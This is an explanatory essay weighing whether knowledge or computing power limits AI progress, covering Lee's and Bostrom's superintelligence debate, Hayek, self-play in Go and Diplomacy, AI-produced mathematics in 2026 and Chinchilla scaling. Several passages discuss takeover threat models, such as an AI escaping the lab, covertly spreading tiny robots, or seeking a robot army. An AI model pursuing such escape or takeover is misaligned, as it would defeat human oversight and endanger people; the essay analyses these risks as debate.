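# Knowledge or computing power: what limits AI progress, and whether data held by people would slow it

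## The argument that knowledge matters more than computing power

An artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from data, which is recorded material such as text, measurements or demonstrations of a task. Learning takes an enormous number of calculations, and the calculations available for training and running the system are its computing power, or compute. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) cite growth in compute of four to five times a year since 2010 for the largest systems. Writers on AI disagree about how much this growth can improve AI. Some expect AI to pass human ability and keep improving, much as chess programs did. Others think that most useful work depends on knowledge of the world, which people gather slowly and which firms, states and individuals often keep to themselves.

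In this dispute, knowledge means the useful information that data contain, so a second textbook on the same subject adds data but little knowledge.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the first view famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He predicted that computers would far exceed people at almost every cognitive task, and warned that an advanced AI could escape from the laboratory and take over the world. The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level is usually called takeoff. A takeoff of months or less counts as fast, though some writers use the word more strictly. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject, defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts only days or weeks.

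In 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out, the journalist Timothy B. Lee responded to it on the news site Vox with five reasons not to worry. The first, according to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), was that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power. Lee developed this argument at length in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a November 2023 essay for his newsletter Understanding AI.

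### Chess, and the student with 200 textbooks

Lee starts from chess because Bostrom had used it. The rules of chess fully specify what any move will do, so a program can work out consequences without gathering information from the world. In 2001, Lee and two fellow students wrote a program that listed every four-move sequence, scored each final position by counting pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook) and worked backwards to the best first move. The program checkmated their professor. With more compute, such a program looks further ahead, and with a better way of scoring positions, it wastes less compute. By 2023 the strongest program, Stockfish, had an Elo rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, since programs and people mostly play in separate pools, but if they were on the same scale, Carlsen could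 expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against Stockfish.

Lee argues that knowledge is at least as important as compute for translating a document, inventing a machine or running an organisation. A translator or an inventor, for example, has to know things that no rulebook contains.

He uses the example of a physics student to explain where the knowledge runs out. She arrives at university with a lot of what psychologists call fluid intelligence, a general capacity to learn and solve new problems, but little crystallised intelligence, the ability that comes from having learned a subject. She quickly learns the physics of Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr. She slows down in graduate school because she is now looking for things that nobody has found. If 20 textbooks took her to the frontier of physics, reading 200 would not make her superhuman at it, since the other 180 would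 mostly repeat what she knows.

In this comparison, language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are students with very low fluid intelligence. They often need thousands of documents on a topic to start understanding it. Researchers call this low sample efficiency, meaning that a system needs a lot of data to learn a given skill. Lee expected sample efficiency to improve, and he thought the shortage of training text that worried people in 2023 might then prove illusory. But a more efficient system would only reach the limit of what people have written down sooner, without going past it, so he suspected that AI performance on many tasks would start to level off around human level.

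Lee's analogy with the graduate student is weaker than it looks. No physicist has also reached the frontiers of chemistry, metallurgy and law, and one reader of the essay objected that a person who reached every frontier at once could probably come up with a lot of novel ideas. Lee also attributes the student's slowdown to a lack of knowledge, but she may be limited partly by how fast she can think. Faster thinking won't help her if she is waiting for a detector to collect more collisions. It might help her enormously if she needs to do a very hard calculation, and the answer may already follow from published measurements.

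### Edison's filaments and Bostrom's reply

According to Lee, new knowledge arrives slowly because it takes trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament, and said genius was one per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. Generals discover which of their assumptions were wrong once the battle has begun. Eric Ries, whose book *The Lean Startup* (2011) influenced a generation of company founders, told them to offer customers a basic working product as early as possible, because founders can easily guess what customers want but can find out only by trying to sell it to them. They all needed real-world data, meaning data that one can get only by observing or acting outside the computer.

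Lee used this argument against one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which a superintelligent AI works out how to get from existing biotechnology to machines that build things atom by atom, covertly spreads tiny robots across the globe, and activates them all at once. Lee was not sure such robots are physically possible. If they are, he expected that developing them would involve years of failed prototypes and machinery as complex and costly as the equipment that makes the most advanced computer chips. The AI would need a great deal of help from people, who would tend to ask about the purpose of the work.

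He put the objection to Bostrom in an interview in October 2023. Bostrom agreed that trial and error was a challenge, but he did not accept that the amount needed is fixed. One molecular structure may work only if several physical quantities have exactly the right values, which the designer then has to measure. A smarter designer, he argued, sees how many structures are possible and picks one that is "more robust to uncertainty". Bostrom compared this to Lego, where the right brick clicks into place without any measuring.

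Bostrom's reply is a good one, and better than Lee's answer to it, which was that a good idea is still only one per cent of an invention. Engineers do what Bostrom describes whenever they add a margin of safety. A reader who agreed with him pointed out that nobody develops skyscrapers by building prototypes and watching them collapse. But engineers can get a new tower right at the first attempt because earlier builders and laboratories spent generations measuring steel, concrete and wind. Bostrom takes such measurements for granted. To know that a design tolerates uncertainty, a designer must know roughly how large the uncertainty is, and in a field without that history somebody has to measure it. Tolerance also usually adds weight or reduces performance, and some machines have little room for either.

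Lee added in the comments that every simulation leaves things out, and that only a physical test can show whether it left out the right things. The reader answered that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre people even if it needed some tests, as long as it needed few enough and ran them quickly enough. That seems right as far as it goes, and it shifts the disagreement from whether tests are needed to how many are needed, in which field, and how long each takes.

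### One AI or many

Lee separates two claims that people often conflate. His weak superintelligence thesis is that Moore's law, the long-running trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, will eventually give AI superhuman performance on most or all cognitive tasks. His strong superintelligence thesis is that a single AI system will master a wide range of tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world. Lee does not deny the weak thesis. When his friend Sam Hammond asked what "special sauce" people have that machines could never reproduce, Lee replied that he did not think there was any. He rejects the strong thesis and has not softened his position. In *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's “situational awareness”* (2024), a response to a former OpenAI researcher, he wrote that he did not expect an intelligence explosion "this decade—or maybe ever".

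Much of the current argument is also about timing. The news outlet Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, describes one camp that thinks AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, and another that expects this to take five years, 20, or more. Both camps accept that such a transformation is possible.

Lee expects many AIs, as well as slow progress, because knowledge is not fungible. A resource is fungible if any unit of it will serve any purpose, as money does. Computing power is fungible, since the owner of a data centre can move it from one task to any other, but knowing a great deal about French literature will not help an AI design a better rocket. If computing power mattered most, Lee reasons, the smartest AI would earn the largest profits, buy the most chips and pull further ahead. If knowledge matters most,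 rocket companies or their partners will build the best AI for designing rockets, and chip companies the best AI for designing chips. Armies and defence contractors, who know how to make weapons, are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI trying to get a robot army. Lee expects a competitive economy rather like the present one.

This step has a gap. One kind of knowledge can't substitute for another, but written knowledge is very easy to copy, and one system can hold many kinds. A model trained on French literature and rocketry has both. So the differences between kinds of knowledge don't alone lead to many separate AIs. Lee also needs the premise that the holders of different kinds of knowledge will keep them apart, which he asserts more than he argues for in the essay.

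Levelling off at human ability would not by itself make AI safe. Another reader told Lee that AIs no cleverer than people, but hundreds of times faster and running in millions of copies, would still be a high risk. Lee replied that a million such AIs could certainly design a rocket sooner than a human team, but somebody would then have to build and test it. This is a fair answer for rockets, but it applies less to aims that an AI could pursue with words and software alone.

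### Hayek's dispersed knowledge

Lee relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek for the premise that knowledge stays scattered. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the idea that a central authority could plan a whole economy. He wrote that if the planner had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be one of pure logic, and economists had already worked out the mathematics. But no one person ever has all the information. It exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people, such as the shipper who knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, the estate agent who makes a living from temporary opportunities, and the manager who knows of a machine standing idle.

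Statisticians cannot convey such facts to a central planner, because they have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must decide. That person can learn from prices the little he needs to know about everywhere else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users around the world economise on it, most without learning why.

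Lee thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to take over repeat the planners' mistake of assuming that enough brainpower will solve any problem. On this reading of Hayek, the obstacle is missing knowledge rather than the difficulty of the calculation. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulation study of economic planning, draws the same distinction, noting that the planner starts with incomplete data and that tastes, techniques and local conditions change while the plan is running. A faster computer would process the available data sooner without supplying what is missing.

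Still, Hayek supports Lee less than Lee suggests. He was writing about knowledge of passing circumstances of time and place, such as where to find a half-empty steamer, and he explicitly set scientific knowledge aside. He allowed that a well-chosen body of experts might be in the best position to command everything known in science. Knowing how to build a rocket engine is surely closer to scientific knowledge than to the kind Hayek was writing about.

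Machines now record much of what only the man on the spot could know in 1945. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can turn local and unspoken know-how into records that a head office can store and copy. They give the example of the retailer Walmart, where a distant executive with detailed sales data and machine learning may now know more than the local shopkeeper about surplus stock or a customer's favourite ice cream. The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their paper, that know-how can travel in the opposite direction, from a franchise's headquarters to the owner of a single restaurant. They disagree about who gains, but agree that AI can move knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay where it was.

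### The claim as a formula

A production function, the economist's name for a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output, makes Lee's central claim more exact. Let K stand for the knowledge an AI can draw on, C for its computing power, and Y for how well it performs some task:

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two inputs have equal weight. The number ρ (rho), which cannot be greater than 1, sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning each is worth little without the other, like a lock and its key. When ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, meaning more of one can replace the other.

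When K = 1 and C = 1, Y is 1 whatever the value of ρ. Suppose compute (C) rises to 100 while knowledge (K) stays at 1. If ρ = −1, the bracket is half of 1 plus half of 1/100, or 0.505, so Y is 1/0.505, or about 2. As ρ approaches 0, Y approaches the square root of K times C, which is 10. If ρ = 0.5, the bracket is half of 1 plus half of 10, or 5.5, so Y is 5.5 squared, or about 30.

| | K = 1, C = 100 | K = 1, C = 10,000 | K = 2, C = 100 |
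|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 2 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Middle case (ρ near 0) | 10 | 100 | 14 |
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 30 | 2,550 | 33 |

If knowledge and compute are strong complements, a second hundredfold increase in compute adds almost nothing to output, because Y cannot rise above 2 while K stays at 1. Knowledge is then the bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it limits output however much compute there is. Doubling knowledge nearly doubles output. If the two are substitutes, increasing compute alone raises Y into the thousands, and doubling knowledge at C = 100 raises Y by less than a tenth. In effect, Lee argues that most important tasks belong in the top row, and Bostrom argues that a clever enough designer can move many of them down the table by making do with fewer facts.

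The function illustrates the dispute and measures nothing. Knowledge has no agreed unit, the equal weights are arbitrary, and ρ presumably differs from task to task. (Economists have tried to estimate how far research labour and compute can replace each other, but that is a different pair of inputs.)

The calculation also assumes that K stays fixed while C grows, which is sometimes clearly wrong. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well the results score. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself, so more compute can produce more knowledge. Readers raised this with Lee, and in a second essay, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he accepted the point for games but doubted that it applies much more widely.

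K can also grow if a system learns more from each piece of data, and the most developed reply to arguments like Lee's relies on this. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, without matching growth in hardware. Forethought expects this to produce learning methods at least as sample-efficient as people. An AI would then need no more examples of a job than a human trainee does, and AI companies could collect them in a few months. On this account, K would rise quickly, so Lee may be right about complements but wrong about the delay.

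### Three questions about the missing knowledge

Lee's essay moves between several different ways of lacking knowledge: Edison did not know which filament would last, and a rogue AI would not know what a weapons maker knows. These have different consequences, and the argument can hold for one and fail for another. It helps to ask of any task:

1. Must the knowledge it needs come from the world, or can an AI calculate it from what it already has?
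2. If the knowledge must come from the world, does it already exist in someone's records?
3. If it does, can the holders keep it back, and will they?

Calculation is enough for chess, so Lee's argument does not apply there. The hard cases are domains where much knowledge is already recorded and it is unclear how much more follows from it. Lee holds that in most domains synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI writes itself, can only summarise what its training set already contained, and that new knowledge comes from interaction with the external world. Mathematics is an obvious difficulty for this view, since mathematicians can find new proofs without making any new observations of the world.

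When the knowledge has to come from the world, the delay depends on whether someone has already gathered it. Tom Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, thinks that for most tasks nobody has. He argues that there is plenty of writing about how to run a company or win a campaign but hardly any record of the steps people take to do it, and that training an AI on such writing is like training a chess system on commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant data. Some of the data could not exist yet, because what customers prefer becomes a fact only when they choose. Reed calls this a Hayekian point, and it is stronger than Lee's because a secret can leak or be sold, while even the incumbent rocket company, which has the advantage of owning a test stand, has to wait for an experiment that nobody has run.

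Lee's prediction of many competing AIs depends on firms and states being able to refuse to share the data they hold, known as proprietary data. A refusal holds an AI back only until someone else sells equivalent data or gathers it afresh. In his replies to readers, Lee argued that delay is likely even without a refusal, because important information is often spread in small pieces through an organisation or industry, and some of it is tacit, meaning that the workers who have it could not put it into words. He added that if a stranger began sending a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would notice and tell them to stop answering.

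An AI company that offers a contract and a large payment is in a different position from an AI trying to get the data from outside, and there is less evidence about this case. Forethought concedes that firms now refuse by default, so much so that vendors of business AI win customers by promising never to train on their data. But it expects that very high prices, or exclusive deals in which the trained AI works only for the firm that supplied the data, would persuade most holders in competitive industries. Reed thinks the holders have far more power than they realise and should use it.

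## Board games and mathematics: progress where a computer can check the answer

In Go and theorem proving, the rules are complete and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded, so more computing power can in principle produce more knowledge without new experiments or observations of the world. Game-playing programs first showed this on a large scale between 2015 and 2017. Evidence from mathematics followed in 2026, but it is less clear.

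### From 160,000 human games to none

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by listing every sequence. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned which moves were worth considering. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was trained. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the human move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors, it predicted correctly 57 per cent of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself for a day, while the training procedure reinforced the moves that had led to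 wins. The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version trained only on human games.

A second network, which estimated who was winning, had too little data to learn from. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results of the human games. The team then had AlphaGo play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the network on a single position from each, which almost eliminated the memorising. The team had used computing power to generate the data it lacked. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

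DeepMind then tried to do without human games because, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, human expertise on some problems is unreliable, unavailable or too expensive. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how the new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

Its training repeats one loop. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The program uses both to explore 1,600 continuations, going back most often to moves that keep turning out well. The share of visits that each move gets forms a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does. The program chooses its moves from π, for both sides, until the game ends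 and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make this number smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The full formula also has a small penalty that discourages memorising. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1, but the search spent 960 of its 1,600 visits on it. Then π for that move is 0.6, and the update pushes p up towards 0.6. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and the update pushes v up too. The next games use the updated network, so the search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

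AlphaZero applied almost the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) matched it against two world-champion programs of the time, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

| Program | Human games | Training | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 160,000 | about a month on 50 graphics processors | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
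| AlphaGo Zero, short run | none | 3 days, 4.9 million self-play games | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | none | 40 days, 29 million self-play games | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | none | passed Stockfish after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | none | passed Elmo in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
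| AlphaZero, Go | none | passed the version that beat Lee Sedol after 8 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero's short run |

Human games gave Go programs a useful start but were a poor guide to the best play. AlphaGo Master, which AlphaGo Zero played after its long training run, had started from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games only. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught network beat it after less than a day of its own training.

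The training times understate how much computation the learning took. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games. That comes to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. The self-play programs also learned slowly from each game. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many in three days. Learning this slowly was workable because the program could generate new games so easily.

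The knowledge gained in training reduced the calculation needed during play. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, and AlphaZero did not lose a game. But calculation was still needed. AlphaGo Zero scored 3,055 on its developers' Elo scale when it played the move its network rated highest without searching ahead, and 5,185 when it searched.

The developers also listed what they had built into the program. The most important item was perfect knowledge of the rules, which let it work out the position after any sequence of moves and score any finished game. As Lee conceded in his second Understanding AI essay, a computer that wins on a digital board has won the real game. AlphaGo Zero explored 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds before making one move, the same number as the materials Edison tried for his filament.

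### Diplomacy, where the rules are not enough

Even with complete rules, self-play may not find everything a player needs. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map of Europe with 75 locations. Of these, 34 are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. All players write orders for their units at the same time, and there are often more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. Attacks usually need support from another unit. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves.

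In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. On each turn, DORA takes a short list of plausible actions for every player and looks for an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player could do much better by changing only their own. Its networks learn from the result. To find good actions missing from the list, DORA starts with an action that already looks good and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. This worked far better than trying random orders.

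This was enough in a two-player variant, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78 per cent after a correction for luck, where 50 per cent would be even. But a program that the team trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90 per cent of the time.

The results were different in the seven-player game, where an agent exactly as good as its six opponents scores one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. DORA scored 11.0 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier agents built on human games, and SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent against six copies of DORA. Both agents therefore scored below an equal share when all their opponents were copies of the other. DORA did better against six copies of a weaker agent that imitated people, scoring 22.8 per cent. When the team trained DORA again from a different random start, one copy from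 either run scored only 3 to 8 per cent against six copies from the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to conventions. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy stays safe however strangely the opponent plays. Seven players who need one another's support can settle into many equilibria. Two allies must agree on which of them attacks and which supports, and their orders must match exactly. Similarly, driving on the left and driving on the right both work, and thinking harder about cars won't reveal which side a particular country uses.

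An agent that began from human games and then improved by self-play scored 36.3 per cent against the six SearchBots. The team got its best results by freezing the part that proposed human-like actions and by stopping the training early, presumably because more self-play was pulling the agent away from habits it needed. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning (2022)* applied this lesson by starting self-play from a model of human play and keeping that model fixed as an anchor throughout. The training procedure randomly sets how closely the agent must keep to the model when choosing a move. CICERO, Meta's agent for the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language, also learned from human games.

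All seven players in these tests were programs, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how DORA would do against people. Even so, Diplomacy supports Lee's view more than Go does. DORA didn't know the other players' conventions, and more computing power would have made it better at its own without revealing theirs. But that knowledge was easy to get, because people had already played and recorded thousands of games.

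### What a proof checker supplies

Mathematics is a more serious test of Lee's expectation that AI will level off near the limit of what people have written down. A proof needs no observations, but it doesn't come with a built-in check like the rules of Go, which determine who won. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from leading specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. If training had to wait for experts to check proofs, it would be as slow as review at a mathematics journal.

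Lean, a programming language for mathematics, replaces part of that review. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. In one proof, an early OpenAI system had to show that a function f(x) differs from ax + b for some number x. It proposed x = 0 and called a standard routine to check the arithmetic. If the arithmetic had failed, Lean would have rejected the proof, however persuasive the rest of the argument looked. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend formal proofs because language models, though increasingly good at reasoning, still make too many mistakes for researchers to rely on them.

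An accepted proof can therefore serve as a training signal, as the game result z does in Go. Every finished game of Go has a winner, so even a weak program learns something by playing itself, but a model that tries a thousand times to prove a hard theorem may get only rejections and have nothing to learn from. The model also has no opponent that improves at the same rate, so somebody has to supply problems of suitable difficulty.

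It is also unclear whether recent progress in mathematics depended on Lean. A member of the Lean community (2025) pointed out that when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, it used no tools during the test and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean may have played a larger part in training later models, or it may have been used mainly to check their work afterwards.

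### FrontierMath and the ten old problems

The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test whose hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions with definite answers. At Tier 4's launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a new set of 43 Tier 4 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on that set in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems changed, though corrections can hardly explain most of the rise. Because the computer checks a model's work against answers supplied by people, errors in those answers make the score less reliable.

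Tier 4 can't settle whether Lee's claim is right, because the people who wrote the questions knew the answers. A model could score 100 per cent by matching what mathematicians already know, without discovering anything new. Epoch AI's separate set of open problems, which no mathematician had solved when the institute chose them, comes closer to testing his claim. So do the results that OpenAI began publishing in the summer of 2026.

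OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives new results on problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. OpenAI says nobody had made progress on the main question of any of these problems for at least ten years. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a skipped step, but Quartz (2026) reports that the published files contain no such gaps.

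OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) interpreted as the cost per problem. He also noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Without that number, we can't tell how reliably a model can go beyond existing knowledge. But the ten proofs are strong evidence that it sometimes can, provided the formal statements match the original problems.

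### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of another unnamed model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. These figures don't give a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and a group can contain several results or only part of an answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked the company to publish the failures too.

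About 42 per cent of the main results in the release have a formal proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two others, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit.

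Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The boldest claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems, and a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, whereas the manuscript claims only that none lie in a particular region. International Business Times found that mathematicians had confirmed neither claim, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the results. So far, machines have checked far more of the release than mathematicians have publicly assessed.

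Reading the manuscripts is slow partly because many are so badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work. Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what the title claims, whether the result matters, and what anyone can build on it. In the parts of mathematics where models now produce proofs in hours, reading and judging them may have become the bottleneck.

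A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes. Such literature searches are useful, but they fit Lee's picture of a system that reaches the limit of recorded knowledge and goes no further.

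### How far the result carries over

If even a modest share of the formally checked results are new, Lee is wrong to expect AI to plateau at the edge of human knowledge in mathematics. His claim that AI-written material can only summarise the AI's training data is also wrong there, because a theorem can follow from the axioms for a century before anyone knows it. The same should hold for the theoretical parts of other subjects, wherever the answer already follows from established facts and the difficulty is working it out.

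Progress in board games and mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI will pass human ability elsewhere. With the rules of Go or a proof checker, a computer can check exactly what the user cares about with very little computation, which is possible in few occupations. A founder who guesses what customers want gets one result after months of work, and even then can't be sure whether to blame the product or the timing. A general gets even fewer results to learn from. Even in the game Diplomacy, which has perfect rules and an exact score, DORA fell short because its success depended on what other players were used to doing.

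The mathematics models also had much more help from people than AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and rediscovered the common human openings by itself. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including much of the mathematical literature. When it works in Lean, it can also use a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have formalised. This makes the new models more like the first AlphaGo, which learned from people before it surpassed them.

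People usually choose the problems as well, although this may be changing. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the highly specific questions in the October release, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, OpenAI may have found a way for a model to generate problems for its own practice. These would serve a purpose like that of the opponent in a board game, which mathematics lacks.

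In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that the company gained access to their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing power. OpenAI denies this, and the dispute is unresolved. If the allegation is true, the result depended partly on unpublished knowledge that the mathematicians had not chosen to share.

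A valid new proof is still an advance if the AI learned from human writing, since human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors. But this reliance limits what we can infer from AI's success in mathematics about fields with a good checker but little written work. AlphaZero went from the rules of chess to superhuman play within hours, but nobody has yet shown an AI going from the axioms of mathematics to its research frontier without learning from what people wrote.

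## Language models: what more computing power buys when text runs short

Developers can add computing power much faster than people can write new text, so it matters how far more compute can make up for a shortage of text. Researchers have measured this for language models, so these models are an unusually good test of Lee's claim that the two are complements.

### The Chinchilla law

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters that reads D tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more.

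Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to make models larger rather than to train them on more text. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

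DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

The team also fitted a formula to its results, now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law:

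L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The term A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to the limited text it has read. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because the words so far never completely determine what comes next.

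The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the text term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding both terms to E gives an error of 1.937, which means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent.

With ten times as much compute, the developer could make the model ten times larger, which would divide the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. Using ten times the text instead would divide the text term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, but that term was twice as large initially. The table shows the resulting errors for these constants and for those from a 2024 replication.

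| Model | Error, 2022 constants | Error, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the size, same text | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Same size, ten times the text | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| Infinite size, same text | 1.853 | 1.892 |
| Infinite size and infinite text (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |

With the 2022 constants, ten times the text is clearly the better choice. It lowers the error almost to 1.853, the lowest that even an infinitely large model could reach on the original 1.4 trillion tokens.

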